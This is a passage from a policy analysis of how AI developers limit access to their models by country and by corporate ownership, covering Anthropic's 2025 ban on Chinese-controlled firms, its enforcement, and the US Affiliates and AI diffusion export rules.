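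Microsoft narrowed this route that October. Feng reported in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* that Microsoft had emailed customers to say it would stop serving individuals in mainland China "due to local regulatory requirements", though companies could keep using the service. The word "local" suggests Chinese rather than American rules, but Microsoft didn't name the rule.

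Microsoft was still selling OpenAI models to Chinese companies in June 2026. MEXC's *Microsoft sells OpenAI models to China's biggest tech firms* (2026) named ByteDance, Ant Group and Tencent among the companies with access. Entarabi, relaying a Bloomberg report, said the service ran from data centres outside China, including in Singapore. Microsoft said it sold only to established companies and monitored use automatically, but Bloomberg's sources said Chinese buyers faced no additional scrutiny. OpenAI had privately urged Microsoft to do more. According to Particle News' *Microsoft sells OpenAI models to major Chinese tech firms through Azure*, OpenAI was worried about distillation. Azure's AI business in China roughly tripled in the year to June 2025, after growing by 400 percent the year before.

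Lu attributes the difference between the two companies to their incentives. OpenAI was a young company with little to lose in China, while Microsoft had a large business there and sales targets to meet. This is also an inference, but it fits the companies' actions better than a difference in how they saw the danger would, since both were selling the same models.

The reach of a country list therefore depends on contracts between companies. OpenAI's list did not bind Microsoft's customers. By contrast, Anthropic's terms for customers who use Claude through Google's cloud allow use only in countries that Anthropic supports (Anthropic, 2024). On its Gemini API page, Google invites people in unlisted places to try the same models through its business cloud platform. A reply to Debbie_Lum in the Google forum thread *Is Hong Kong workspace account being discriminated for using AI?* gave the same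 advice. A country's absence from Google's API list may mean only that customers there have to use another Google product.

### Why each country is missing

The companies have published very little about their reasons for excluding countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives the fullest statement, attributing the exclusions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" without saying which risk applies to which country. Most of that announcement concerns companies controlled from China, which its new ownership rule targets. Google has said it would expand the Gemini app in a way consistent with "local regulations and our AI principles". OpenAI has given no general reason. The reasons for excluding particular countries therefore have to be inferred, with varying confidence.

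Sanctions law most likely explains why all three developers leave out Cuba, Iran and North Korea, since the United States bans nearly all trade with those countries. Anthropic's treatment of Ukraine supports this explanation. In 2024, Anthropic's list excluded Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk, the three Ukrainian regions under a US embargo, but not Kherson or Zaporizhzhia. The embargo explains this difference better than concern about Russian forces would, because they occupied territory in all five regions.

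Anthropic still excluded Syria in April 2026, and OpenAI and Google still did in June, a year after the comprehensive US sanctions ended. This is weak evidence that the companies don't simply track embargoes, because other US restrictions on Syria outlasted the sanctions, and a company that rarely reviews its list would also have left Syria off.

Russia and Belarus are not under a comprehensive embargo, but sanctions on their banks and companies make it harder to collect payment, and Russia is also a security concern. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft identified five hacking groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and OpenAI closed their accounts. But misuse alone doesn't get a country excluded. The Decoder notes that OpenAI also reported covert propaganda campaigns from Israel, which stayed on OpenAI's supported-country list.

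No specific reason is on record for excluding Afghanistan, Myanmar or Venezuela, and a strict legal bar is unlikely because the companies disagree about them. Commercial choice probably matters more, both for these three and for the countries that only Anthropic excludes. Many of these countries are poor or at war, so a cautious company may have decided that the likely revenue did not justify the legal work. Ten of the thirteen countries that Anthropic excludes and OpenAI serves are also under a US arms embargo, so Anthropic may have started from that list or a similar one. But an arms embargo doesn't forbid selling chatbot subscriptions, and Anthropic hasn't said that it used such a list.

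Hong Kong shows how much discretion the companies have over their supported-country lists. In 2023, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft would tell The Wall Street Journal why access there was limited, according to Marketing-Interactive. Microsoft nevertheless began offering OpenAI's models to businesses in the city in March 2023, and Google made Gemini available to paying business users in 2024. When Google opened the Gemini web app to everyone there in 2026, its local head of sales spoke of creativity and productivity, according to Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026). The Gemini API was still unavailable in the city in June 2026.

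Mainland China's exclusion has the most possible explanations, because security, commercial rivalry and local censorship could each account for it. China has long blocked ChatGPT itself, and in February 2023 Chinese regulators told Tencent, Ant Group and other technology companies not to offer it to the public. Lu points out that OpenAI's block came before that instruction and so cannot have been caused by it, although OpenAI may have expected trouble with the censors. Even if OpenAI added China to its list, the Chinese government could keep ChatGPT blocked.

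## Anthropic's 2025 ban on companies controlled from excluded countries

Location checks stop a Chinese company's staff in Shanghai but not its staff in Singapore, who have local phone numbers and bank cards. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic tried to close that gap by banning companies based on who owns them, wherever they operate. It said companies from restricted regions were still reaching Claude, for example through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. The Financial Times had noticed a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

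The rule bars any organisation whose owners control it from a place Anthropic doesn't serve, including any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such places. It took effect immediately and covers customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud. It applies to every excluded country, so it bars the Nairobi office of an Ethiopian company as well as the Singapore office of a Chinese one. The Decoder described the rule's targets more narrowly, as countries that the US classifies as adversaries.

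### Working out who owns a company

Suppose a Beijing company owns 80 percent of a Dutch holding company, which owns 70 percent of a software firm in Singapore. Singaporean investors own the rest of the firm. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Beijing company an indirect interest of 56 percent, so the Singapore firm may not use Claude, even if all its employees are Singaporean.

If both stakes are 60 percent, the Beijing company's indirect stake in the Singapore firm is only 36 percent. But the Beijing company can still outvote everyone else at the Dutch company, which can outvote everyone else at the Singapore firm. Anthropic didn't say whether it multiplies stakes or follows the chain of majority votes. The method may not matter here, because the general ban on control from an excluded country would probably cover the firm either way.

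The 50 percent test doesn't cover a firm that is 30 percent owned by a Chinese company, even if that company can appoint most of the firm's directors. The general ban probably does, but Anthropic didn't say how much influence amounts to control. The 50 percent test also doesn't cover a joint venture split exactly in half. If two unrelated Chinese companies each own 30 percent of a firm, the test covers it only if Anthropic adds their stakes together, and Anthropic didn't say whether it does.

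The 2025 announcement did not specify whether an investment fund's owners are its managers or its investors. This left unclear how the ban would apply to a fund run from California with mostly Chinese money, or to one run from Shanghai with mostly European money. The announcement also referred only to stakes held by companies, so it was unclear whether a Chinese entrepreneur living in Singapore who personally owned a firm there could use Claude.

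Anthropic revised its wording a year later. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced new usage rules taking effect on 12 November and directed readers to a separate Supported Regions Policy. According to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, that policy bars companies under the direct or indirect majority control of persons from unsupported places, and Anthropic presented it as a clarification of existing rules. 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026), citing the news agency RIA Novosti, reported that the policy covers control by citizens of those countries as well as by companies, which would bar the entrepreneur's firm.

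The revision also covers an excluded organisation's employees wherever they are, so a Russian company's engineer may not use Claude from Berlin. According to the-geek.ru's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026), citizenship alone is not a ground for refusal, so a Russian citizen in Berlin who works for an independent German company may use it.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers to comply with the Supported Regions Policy, so a company that hides its Chinese parent breaches its contract with Anthropic but doesn't necessarily break any law.

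### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic mainly argued that companies controlled by authoritarian states face legal requirements to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they find these hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. This explains why Anthropic looks at ownership instead of location. The Chinese government can give orders to a parent company in Beijing, which can pass them on to a subsidiary in Singapore.

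The duty to cooperate seems more serious here than the duty to share data. A customer that cooperates can let an intelligence service use its account, while one that shares data can hand over its own files and Claude's answers but not model weights. The argument fits China much better than some of the other countries the rule covers. Anthropic spoke of "authoritarian regions like China" and did not claim that each of the twenty or so governments on its list makes such demands of companies abroad.

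Anthropic also feared that these companies would use Claude to build products that "ultimately serve adversarial military and intelligence services". Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an executive gave the Financial Times a similar account. The article adds examples of how Chinese companies were helping the country's army, such as designing underwater drones and supporting real-time combat decisions. Such military uses are a reason to keep a capable general-purpose model away from a military supplier, whether or not the model contains information about pathogens.

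Anthropic was also concerned about distillation, which it presented as a way for Chinese companies to advance their own AI development. This is a serious concern with Alibaba, which develops its own models, but it barely applies to a Chinese-owned hotel chain. Anthropic could also have argued that distillation poses a weapons risk, because a model that copied Claude's abilities would not come with Claude's filters, but it didn't make that argument.

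The last reason was openly commercial. Anthropic did not want these companies to use its models to compete with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries, a group that includes Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued publicly for technological sanctions on China, particularly after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek earlier that year. A sceptic could still see the whole rule as protection against rivals. Both commercial and security motives support the rule, so it isn't evidence of which mattered more.

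Anthropic did not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or any capability threshold, in the announcement. It came closest in a passage on public policy, where it called for testing AI models for abilities relevant to national security, including those that US adversaries could exploit. Those tests could well cover biological abilities, but Anthropic did not give their results as a reason for the ban.

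The ban's scope counts against a connection to Anthropic's safety framework, though the timing might suggest one, since Anthropic had added "state programs" to the framework only five months earlier. The ban applied to every Claude model, including the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. A rule prompted by a dangerous new ability would more likely have started with the models that had it.

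### The cost, and the response in China

The same executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", and acknowledged that some of the business would probably go to competitors. That is some evidence of sincerity, though Anthropic could afford the loss. It had just raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation, according to an AFP report published by TRT World, *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

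The Financial Times named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies that the rule could affect. Tom's Hardware reported that the rule also cut off any company those three had invested in. The published wording supports that only if the Chinese investor has a majority stake or some other form of control.

AFP's report quoted Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international law firms in China, but included no comment from the Chinese government or the affected companies. Cook called the ban the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. He expected its immediate commercial effect to be modest because the affected companies were already choosing Chinese technology. The Decoder also expected Chinese companies to keep relying on domestic models such as Qwen and DeepSeek until American developers could train on a much larger scale than China's hardware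 allowed.

Some of the affected companies kept using Claude. In July 2026, ten months after Anthropic announced the ban, the Financial Times reported that Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. The ownership rule was meant to end such arrangements. The newspaper also reported that ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions they used through VPNs. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, which relayed the findings, noted that these practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not US or Chinese law.

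According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that Washington might restrict AI companies' dealings with Chinese entities and that Beijing might retaliate by limiting access to American models. Anthropic also warned that future US rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China, which suggests that the 2025 ban went beyond what US law required.

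### Identity checks and other enforcement

A company's true owner is harder to detect than an internet address, so Anthropic looks for indirect signs, such as a computer set to a Chinese time zone. It also pursues "transfer stations", services that relay requests from users in China through Claude accounts held elsewhere. In July, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company was stepping up this detection.

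In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users to prove their identity, in some cases with a government document and a selfie. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that using Claude from an unsupported place or reselling an account without authorisation can lead to a check. A passport identifies the user but not the owners of the user's employer, so these checks are better suited to catching false identities and resellers than to applying the 50 percent test.

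Users with Chinese passports have reported different outcomes. One said their passport passed a review but Anthropic later revoked their access. Another passed a check on 31 October, then lost the account after a second review on 12 November, the day the revised policy took effect. Others kept their accounts. The tabloid Life.ru reported in *Anthropic исключила Крым и новые регионы РФ из зоны доступа* that some Russian users living abroad said they were cut off almost immediately after showing a Russian passport. It added that Anthropic had not named Russian citizenship as a ground for blocking anyone.

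These reports don't show that Anthropic secretly bans users by nationality. They come from users who chose to complain, and a closed account may have had another problem, such as a connection from inside China. But a reviewer who can't trace a user's employer may well treat the user's passport as a warning sign, and then the rule would affect people it doesn't formally cover. By 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed.

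Anthropic's share filing gives a rough idea of how much revenue enforcement could put at risk. Customers that Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms accounted for 5 to 7 percent of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* put revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, and 5 to 7 percent of that would be about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. The percentage covers violations of every kind, so the part due to Chinese ownership could be much smaller. Kommersant reported that Anthropic linked the November tightening to its coming share sale and wanted to remove customers who broke the regional rules before the sale.

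### Whether other developers followed

Cook had predicted that the ban would raise the question of whether other companies should do the same. In July 2026, Anthropic still called itself the only frontier AI company that restricted sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries outside China. Anthropic has an interest in making this claim, but it is consistent with what Anthropic's main competitors have done.

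OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* restricts access by location. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that from 20 November 2026 it would screen outside services that give their users direct access to its models. This could close off some resellers, but the screening is based on who passes on access, not on who owns the customer.

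Microsoft was still selling OpenAI's models to ByteDance, Ant and Tencent in June 2026, so it had no ban on Chinese ownership. The main evidence that Google had no such ban is Anthropic's claim to be the only company with one. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary might be barred from Claude but free to buy models from all three competitors. Any weapons program buying through such a subsidiary would lose one of several suppliers.

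### The Commerce Department's 50 percent rule

Later in September 2025, the US government adopted its own ownership rule, which covers exports rather than chatbot accounts. The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule builds on existing lists of restricted foreign parties, mainly the Entity List, which names organisations the department considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The rule also covers listed military end users and certain people and companies under sanctions. Before the change, a subsidiary could avoid its parent's restrictions if it was a separate company and was not listed itself.

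Under the Affiliates Rule, the restrictions on a listed party extend to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that exporters must add stakes together, so a company is restricted if two listed companies own 30 and 20 percent of it. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. In the earlier example with two stakes of 60 percent, if the Beijing company were on the Entity List, the Dutch company would become a restricted party and its restrictions would extend to the Singapore firm.

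The rule depends on ownership, so a listed company that owns only 30 percent of a customer does not trigger it, even if it appoints most of the customer's directors. Exporters may still need to look more closely at such a customer. The rule also exempts companies formed in the United States. Anthropic's ban has no such exception, so the American subsidiary of a Chinese company may not use Claude.

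More importantly, Anthropic's rule treats all of a country's companies alike, while the Commerce Department's rule is based on particular listed organisations, so being owned by an unlisted Chinese toymaker doesn't make a company restricted. Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) says the parties covered include some under sanctions for work on weapons of mass destruction. Many others are listed for different reasons, but at least part of the Affiliates Rule is tied directly to weapons programs.

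The rule was in force for about six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, the department suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. In exchange, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). In *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) warned companies that the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless the department acted.

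The department extended the suspension days before it was due to end. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on 5 November, moved the end date to 10 January 2027. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) traces that date to the two governments' trade truce, which they extended in September to the same day. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says the department gave no substantive reason of its own and stresses that a suspension is not a repeal.

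Officials had therefore traded an ownership control for access to minerals, although the restrictions on the listed parties themselves stayed in place. The resulting dates are hard to read as a measure of how dangerous any weapons program was. Anthropic kept its own rule throughout.

In November 2026, the US government adopted a test much closer to Anthropic's. Its rule on remote access to advanced chips also traces a customer to the home country of its ultimate parent company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as part of a long effort to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for military and civilian AI.

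| Rule | Whose ownership counts | Test | What it restricts | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Companies from any excluded country and, since November 2026, other persons from there | More than 50 percent, or control | Use of Claude | In force |
| Affiliates Rule | Particular foreign parties on US lists | 50 percent or more, with stakes added together | Exports to foreign companies | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
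| Remote-access rule | Parent companies in arms-embargoed countries or Macau | Location of the ultimate parent's headquarters | Advanced chips for data centres that supply large amounts of computing | In force |

The two country-based tests differ in marginal cases. A Haitian company's foreign subsidiary falls under the chip rule but may use Claude. The chip rule does not cover an Ethiopian company's foreign subsidiary, though Anthropic's ban does.

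### Does ownership point to a weapons program?

Hardly any companies with Chinese, Russian or Ethiopian owners have anything to do with CBRN weapons, and Anthropic's rule bars payment companies and video-game studios along with military suppliers. It also misses weapons programs that buy through a local company with local owners, or that belong to a supported country such as Pakistan or Israel. If Anthropic had wanted to identify weapons programs, it could have started with organisations already under sanctions for weapons work and then looked for their subsidiaries, much as the Affiliates Rule does.

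Anthropic's argument about compulsion is one reply. A games studio that has no link to the Chinese state today could still receive an order from it later. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies seek data for national security purposes or criminal investigations. It is less clear how far these duties bind a subsidiary in Singapore, but the parent company in China is subject to them and can tell the subsidiary what to do. On this view, Anthropic can learn little from the studio's present business, because the risk depends on whom the studio would have to obey.

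That is a good reason to distrust Chinese ownership in general, but a weaker reason to think the rule is about weapons programs. A studio compelled to cooperate would give a weapons laboratory another way to open an account, but the laboratory would still face the same filters as any other user. It could also get an account by recruiting someone with no Chinese employer. The intelligence law applies to citizens as well as organisations, yet Anthropic doesn't formally exclude a Chinese citizen who works for an independent company in Berlin. There are decent reasons for that, since a nationality ban would punish many people for their passports, and companies can use Claude on a much larger scale than individuals. But scale matters most for distillation and for building military software, and a weapons team with a few hard questions might need only one account.

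Democratic governments, including the American one, can also order companies to hand over data, so having that power doesn't by itself distinguish dangerous states from safe ones. Anthropic objects to how it expects authoritarian governments to use that power, and it said it wanted AI to serve "US and allied strategic interests". A rival's civilian AI industry might conflict with that aim even though an ally's nuclear weapons program doesn't.

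## The US AI diffusion rule: three groups of countries and their abolition

Eight months before Anthropic announced its ownership ban, the US government sorted all countries into three groups for access to AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the groups in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the diffusion rule. The rule tightened existing limits on advanced chips and added a control on model weights. It took effect on 13 January 2025, in the last full week of the Biden administration, but companies had until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration abandoned it two days before that deadline.

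BIS never enforced the rule, but it is still useful evidence of how officials think, because they published how they sorted every country and why. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not done that for their own lists.

### The three groups

The favoured group had 18 foreign members: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS gave two criteria for membership. A member's government had to have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology to forbidden buyers. The country also needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to serve the shared security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies.

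The most restricted group consisted of Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS called them "countries of concern" and kept its strict existing rules on selling them chips. BIS took this group from another list, so a country could be added or removed for reasons unrelated to AI.

Every other country was in the middle group, which BIS defined only as "all other destinations". It included India, Israel, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Switzerland, along with 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

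Commentators called the groups tiers. ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* used the term "three-tier system", and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* put the 18 partners in "Tier 1". The word does not appear in the rule's preamble, country lists or main licensing provisions, which refer to the partners by the number of the supplement that lists them.

| Where the company and its ultimate parent are based | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models | Use through an app or API |
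|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 partners | No licence needed if the buyer made certain promises | No licence needed if the buyer stored them securely | No new restriction |
| Middle group | Small orders free, larger ones subject to limits | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | No new restriction |
| D:5 and Macau | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial for the most powerful chips | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial | No new restriction |

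BIS measured chips by their total processing performance, or TPP. The Vanguard USA relayed an estimate, made for a later rule, that 12 million TPP is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. By that estimate, a company in the middle group could import about 1,700 chips a year without a licence. Beyond that, BIS would normally grant licences until the company's country had received about 49,000 chips from 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse them. This country limit was the same for India as for Malta, but a government could double it by giving the US government security assurances.

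Companies that ran data centres could avoid the national limit by passing a security review. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that an approved company's chips did not count against its host country's total. Instead, the company had its own limit in each country where it was approved. This limit rose from about 40,000 chips in early 2025 to about 317,000 in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep each company's largest cluster in the middle group of countries about a year, or one generation of models, behind what the most advanced developers would need.

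BIS also wanted most computing power to stay in the favoured countries. A company with the widest approval from a partner country could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. An American company had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

### The control on model weights

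The new control, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of any closed-weight model trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS used the amount of computation as a stand-in for a model's capability, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

The rule includes a worked example of how to count training operations. In a simple network with *N* parameters, processing one piece of training data takes about 2*N* operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4*N*, so training on *D* pieces takes 6*ND*. By the same formula, a language model with one trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens (word fragments).

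BIS set the line at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, above that line, to "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten US security. In that respect the line resembles a capability threshold in a safety framework. But it measures training compute, so a developer could apply it without testing whether the model could help anyone make a weapon.

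Exporting the weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the partner countries. An exception allowed companies headquartered in a partner country to store the weights anywhere except Macau and countries in group D:5, as long as the facility met specified security standards. An American developer could therefore keep the weights of its best model in a secure data centre it ran in India, but could not expect permission to give them to an Indian company.

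The rule also gave more weight to where a company was based than to its employees' nationality. US law normally treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a partner country from the new worldwide licence requirement. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American developer could therefore work with its weights without a licence under that requirement. Anthropic's ownership rule later drew a similar distinction between a user's nationality and a user's employer.

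BIS claimed authority over model weights produced anywhere with advanced chips subject to US export rules. It had found that many foreign developers depended on such chips. A developer in Abu Dhabi that trained a large closed model on Nvidia hardware would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a company in Cairo.

BIS also tried to stop developers from staying below the computation threshold by training on the output of someone else's model. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data that a single other model had generated, the developer had to count the computation spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the computation used to train that model. A small model distilled from a very large closed one could therefore come under the control, even if its own training had used little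 computation. Distillation remained legal under the rule, but exporting the resulting model might have required a licence.

The rule exempted published weights and models made by adding a modest amount of training to published ones. BIS knew of no published model above 10^26 operations and judged that, for now, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. For example, small research groups could use the models to study safety, and governments could examine them for dangers.

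A closed model was also exempt if it was no more capable than the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model's weights when they could download something at least as good for free. This makes sense as export policy, but a model could become exempt without becoming any less dangerous. If someone published a model that could help design a pathogen, closed models of similar general ability would become exempt even though the publication had increased the threat.

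### How the rule treated three companies

Under the rule, a French company with no foreign parent could buy advanced chips without a licence once it promised not to pass them to prohibited users. For large orders, the seller had to send that promise to BIS. The company could also receive the weights of the most powerful American models if it stored them securely. If it rented out its chips, it had to refuse any Indian or Chinese customer who wanted enough computing power to train a model above the 10^26 threshold.

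An Indian company faced more obstacles. It could get about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, more under India's national limit, and still more if BIS approved it as a data-centre operator. BIS said companies in the middle group would be able to develop any model "short of the frontier". The company was unlikely to get the weights of frontier models, because it did not qualify for the exception and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to its licence application. It could still download published weights freely.

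The third company is incorporated in France, has its offices in Lyon and employs only French staff, but its parent is in Shanghai. It gets almost none of the benefits of being in France. The exceptions for partner companies depend on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, so BIS would presumptively deny it a licence for the most powerful chips or the weights. It could not even use the allowance for small orders, though the independent Indian company could.

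All three companies could use the same models through an API. BIS controlled where weights and chips were located, and stated that it was imposing no new restrictions on access through applications and APIs. Other sanctions and the developers' own terms still applied. In early 2025, the Lyon company could open a Claude account if it met Anthropic's terms, although the US government would by default have refused to let it hold Claude's weights. Anthropic's ban that September cut off the account as well.

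The government's groups and the developers' lists therefore controlled mostly different things. India, for example, was in the middle group for model weights but was a supported country for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

### Did weapons of mass destruction decide the groups?

Weapons of mass destruction were one of BIS's main reasons for the rule. The preamble cites a US intelligence assessment that AI could lower the barriers for non-experts to develop such weapons. It gives the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that supplies protocols and helps troubleshoot experiments. It also cites the Department of Homeland Security, which thought AI might lower these barriers for states as well as for groups and individuals. The other dangers were advanced military systems, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

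Concern about weapons was also why BIS wanted to control model weights in particular. Someone who has the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards against weapons work, and thieves can copy them and send them anywhere, so a single leak could be permanent. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation gaining lasting access to everything a model could do.

These are serious reasons to control weights everywhere, but they explain much less about why each country was put in its group. Neither of the two criteria for the favoured group concerned whether a country had a weapons program, and its members included two nuclear powers, France and the United Kingdom. Taiwan also belonged, although the Commerce Department lists it in Group D:3 for chemical and biological concerns.

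The rule gave India, Israel, Switzerland and Portugal the same default chip limit and the same presumption against receiving weights. India has nuclear weapons and Israel is widely believed to have them, but the Commerce Department includes Israel in all three of its weapons groups and India in none. If BIS had sorted countries by its own weapons concerns, it should have put India and Israel in different groups and restricted Israel much more than Switzerland. The most restricted group included Haiti and Somalia as well as North Korea.

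A defender of the rule could answer that its concern was model weights leaking to a weapons program in another country, rather than the recipient's own program. On this view, a careless country without nuclear weapons could be a riskier destination than a careful country that has them. This reading fits the preamble better, since the preamble discusses theft and diversion throughout. It also explains why non-nuclear countries were in the middle group.

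But that answer doesn't fully explain why the rule treated France and Portugal differently. A French company could keep a frontier model in a secure building in Lisbon without a licence, while a Portuguese company operating the same building with the same guards and software would face a presumption of denial. Portugal also applies the same EU export-control regulation as France. BIS gave no country-by-country reasons. The difference might reflect confidence in how well each government enforces that regulation, or the second criterion, which favoured countries whose companies would use advanced AI in the allies' interest.

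The formal classification supports the same conclusion. BIS gives reasons for each entry on the US control list, with separate codes for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns. For 4E091 it chose "regional stability" and "anti-terrorism". Regional stability is a broad heading that BIS also uses for chips, so it doesn't rule out concern about weapons. Still, BIS did not formally classify frontier model weights as a weapons-proliferation item, even though it repeatedly warned about weapons in the rule.

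The link to weapons is strongest for China. BIS recalled that its 2022 chip controls were partly meant to stop China from improving calculations in the design and testing of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. It made no such finding about Haiti, which was in the group because of the arms embargo.

### The objections and the defence

The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The rule had split the EU's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely, by putting Germany and Poland in different groups.

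Nvidia, which sells most of the chips concerned, attacked the rule in a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs. He argued that controlling technology worldwide would weaken America's lead without improving its security. In February 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported strict security standards for data centres but opposed the limits on quantity, which he thought would push countries in the middle group towards Chinese suppliers. Both companies stood to lose sales, but Smith's argument doesn't depend on that, because a country that cannot be sure of getting American chips in three years has a reason to look for others now.

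The rule's defenders replied that the existing controls were easy to get around. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without restrictions. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk that Chinese companies could also rent the chips abroad instead of buying them. He said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. By his estimate, much of the Malaysian capacity served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

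Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research institute RAND, asked more generally on the same podcast whether it was in America's interest to have enormous AI facilities built on the plains of Kazakhstan. A limit on the number of chips directly addresses this worry, which is that the host country would have the means to train a frontier model even if every chip stayed where the exporter sent it.

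BIS had tried to reduce the burden with the allowance for small orders and the separate limits for approved companies. These measures weaken the complaint that ordinary commerce would stop, but they don't explain why Poland and Switzerland had the same default limit as Malaysia. Patel's evidence supports closer checks on Malaysian data centres and their customers, but gives little support to a cap on Swiss ones.

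### Rescinded in May 2025, repealed in November 2026

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". These objections were economic and diplomatic, and the department did not dispute that model weights could help someone make a weapon.

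The announcement did not repeal the rule. Mondaq reports that BIS planned to revoke it formally later, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told enforcement staff not to enforce it in the meantime. The department had promised a replacement, but none appeared for 18 months. During that time, 4E091 and the list of partner countries remained in the published regulations, although companies had been told they could ignore them.

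BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule in its rule on remote access to chips, which it released on 16 November 2026 and which took effect three days later. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the repeal removed provisions including the worldwide chip licence, the control on model weights, the extension of that control to models trained abroad and the exception for partner countries. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) gives the Federal Register citation. The diffusion rule had existed for 22 months, and BIS noted that it "has never been enforced".

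### What BIS did in the meantime

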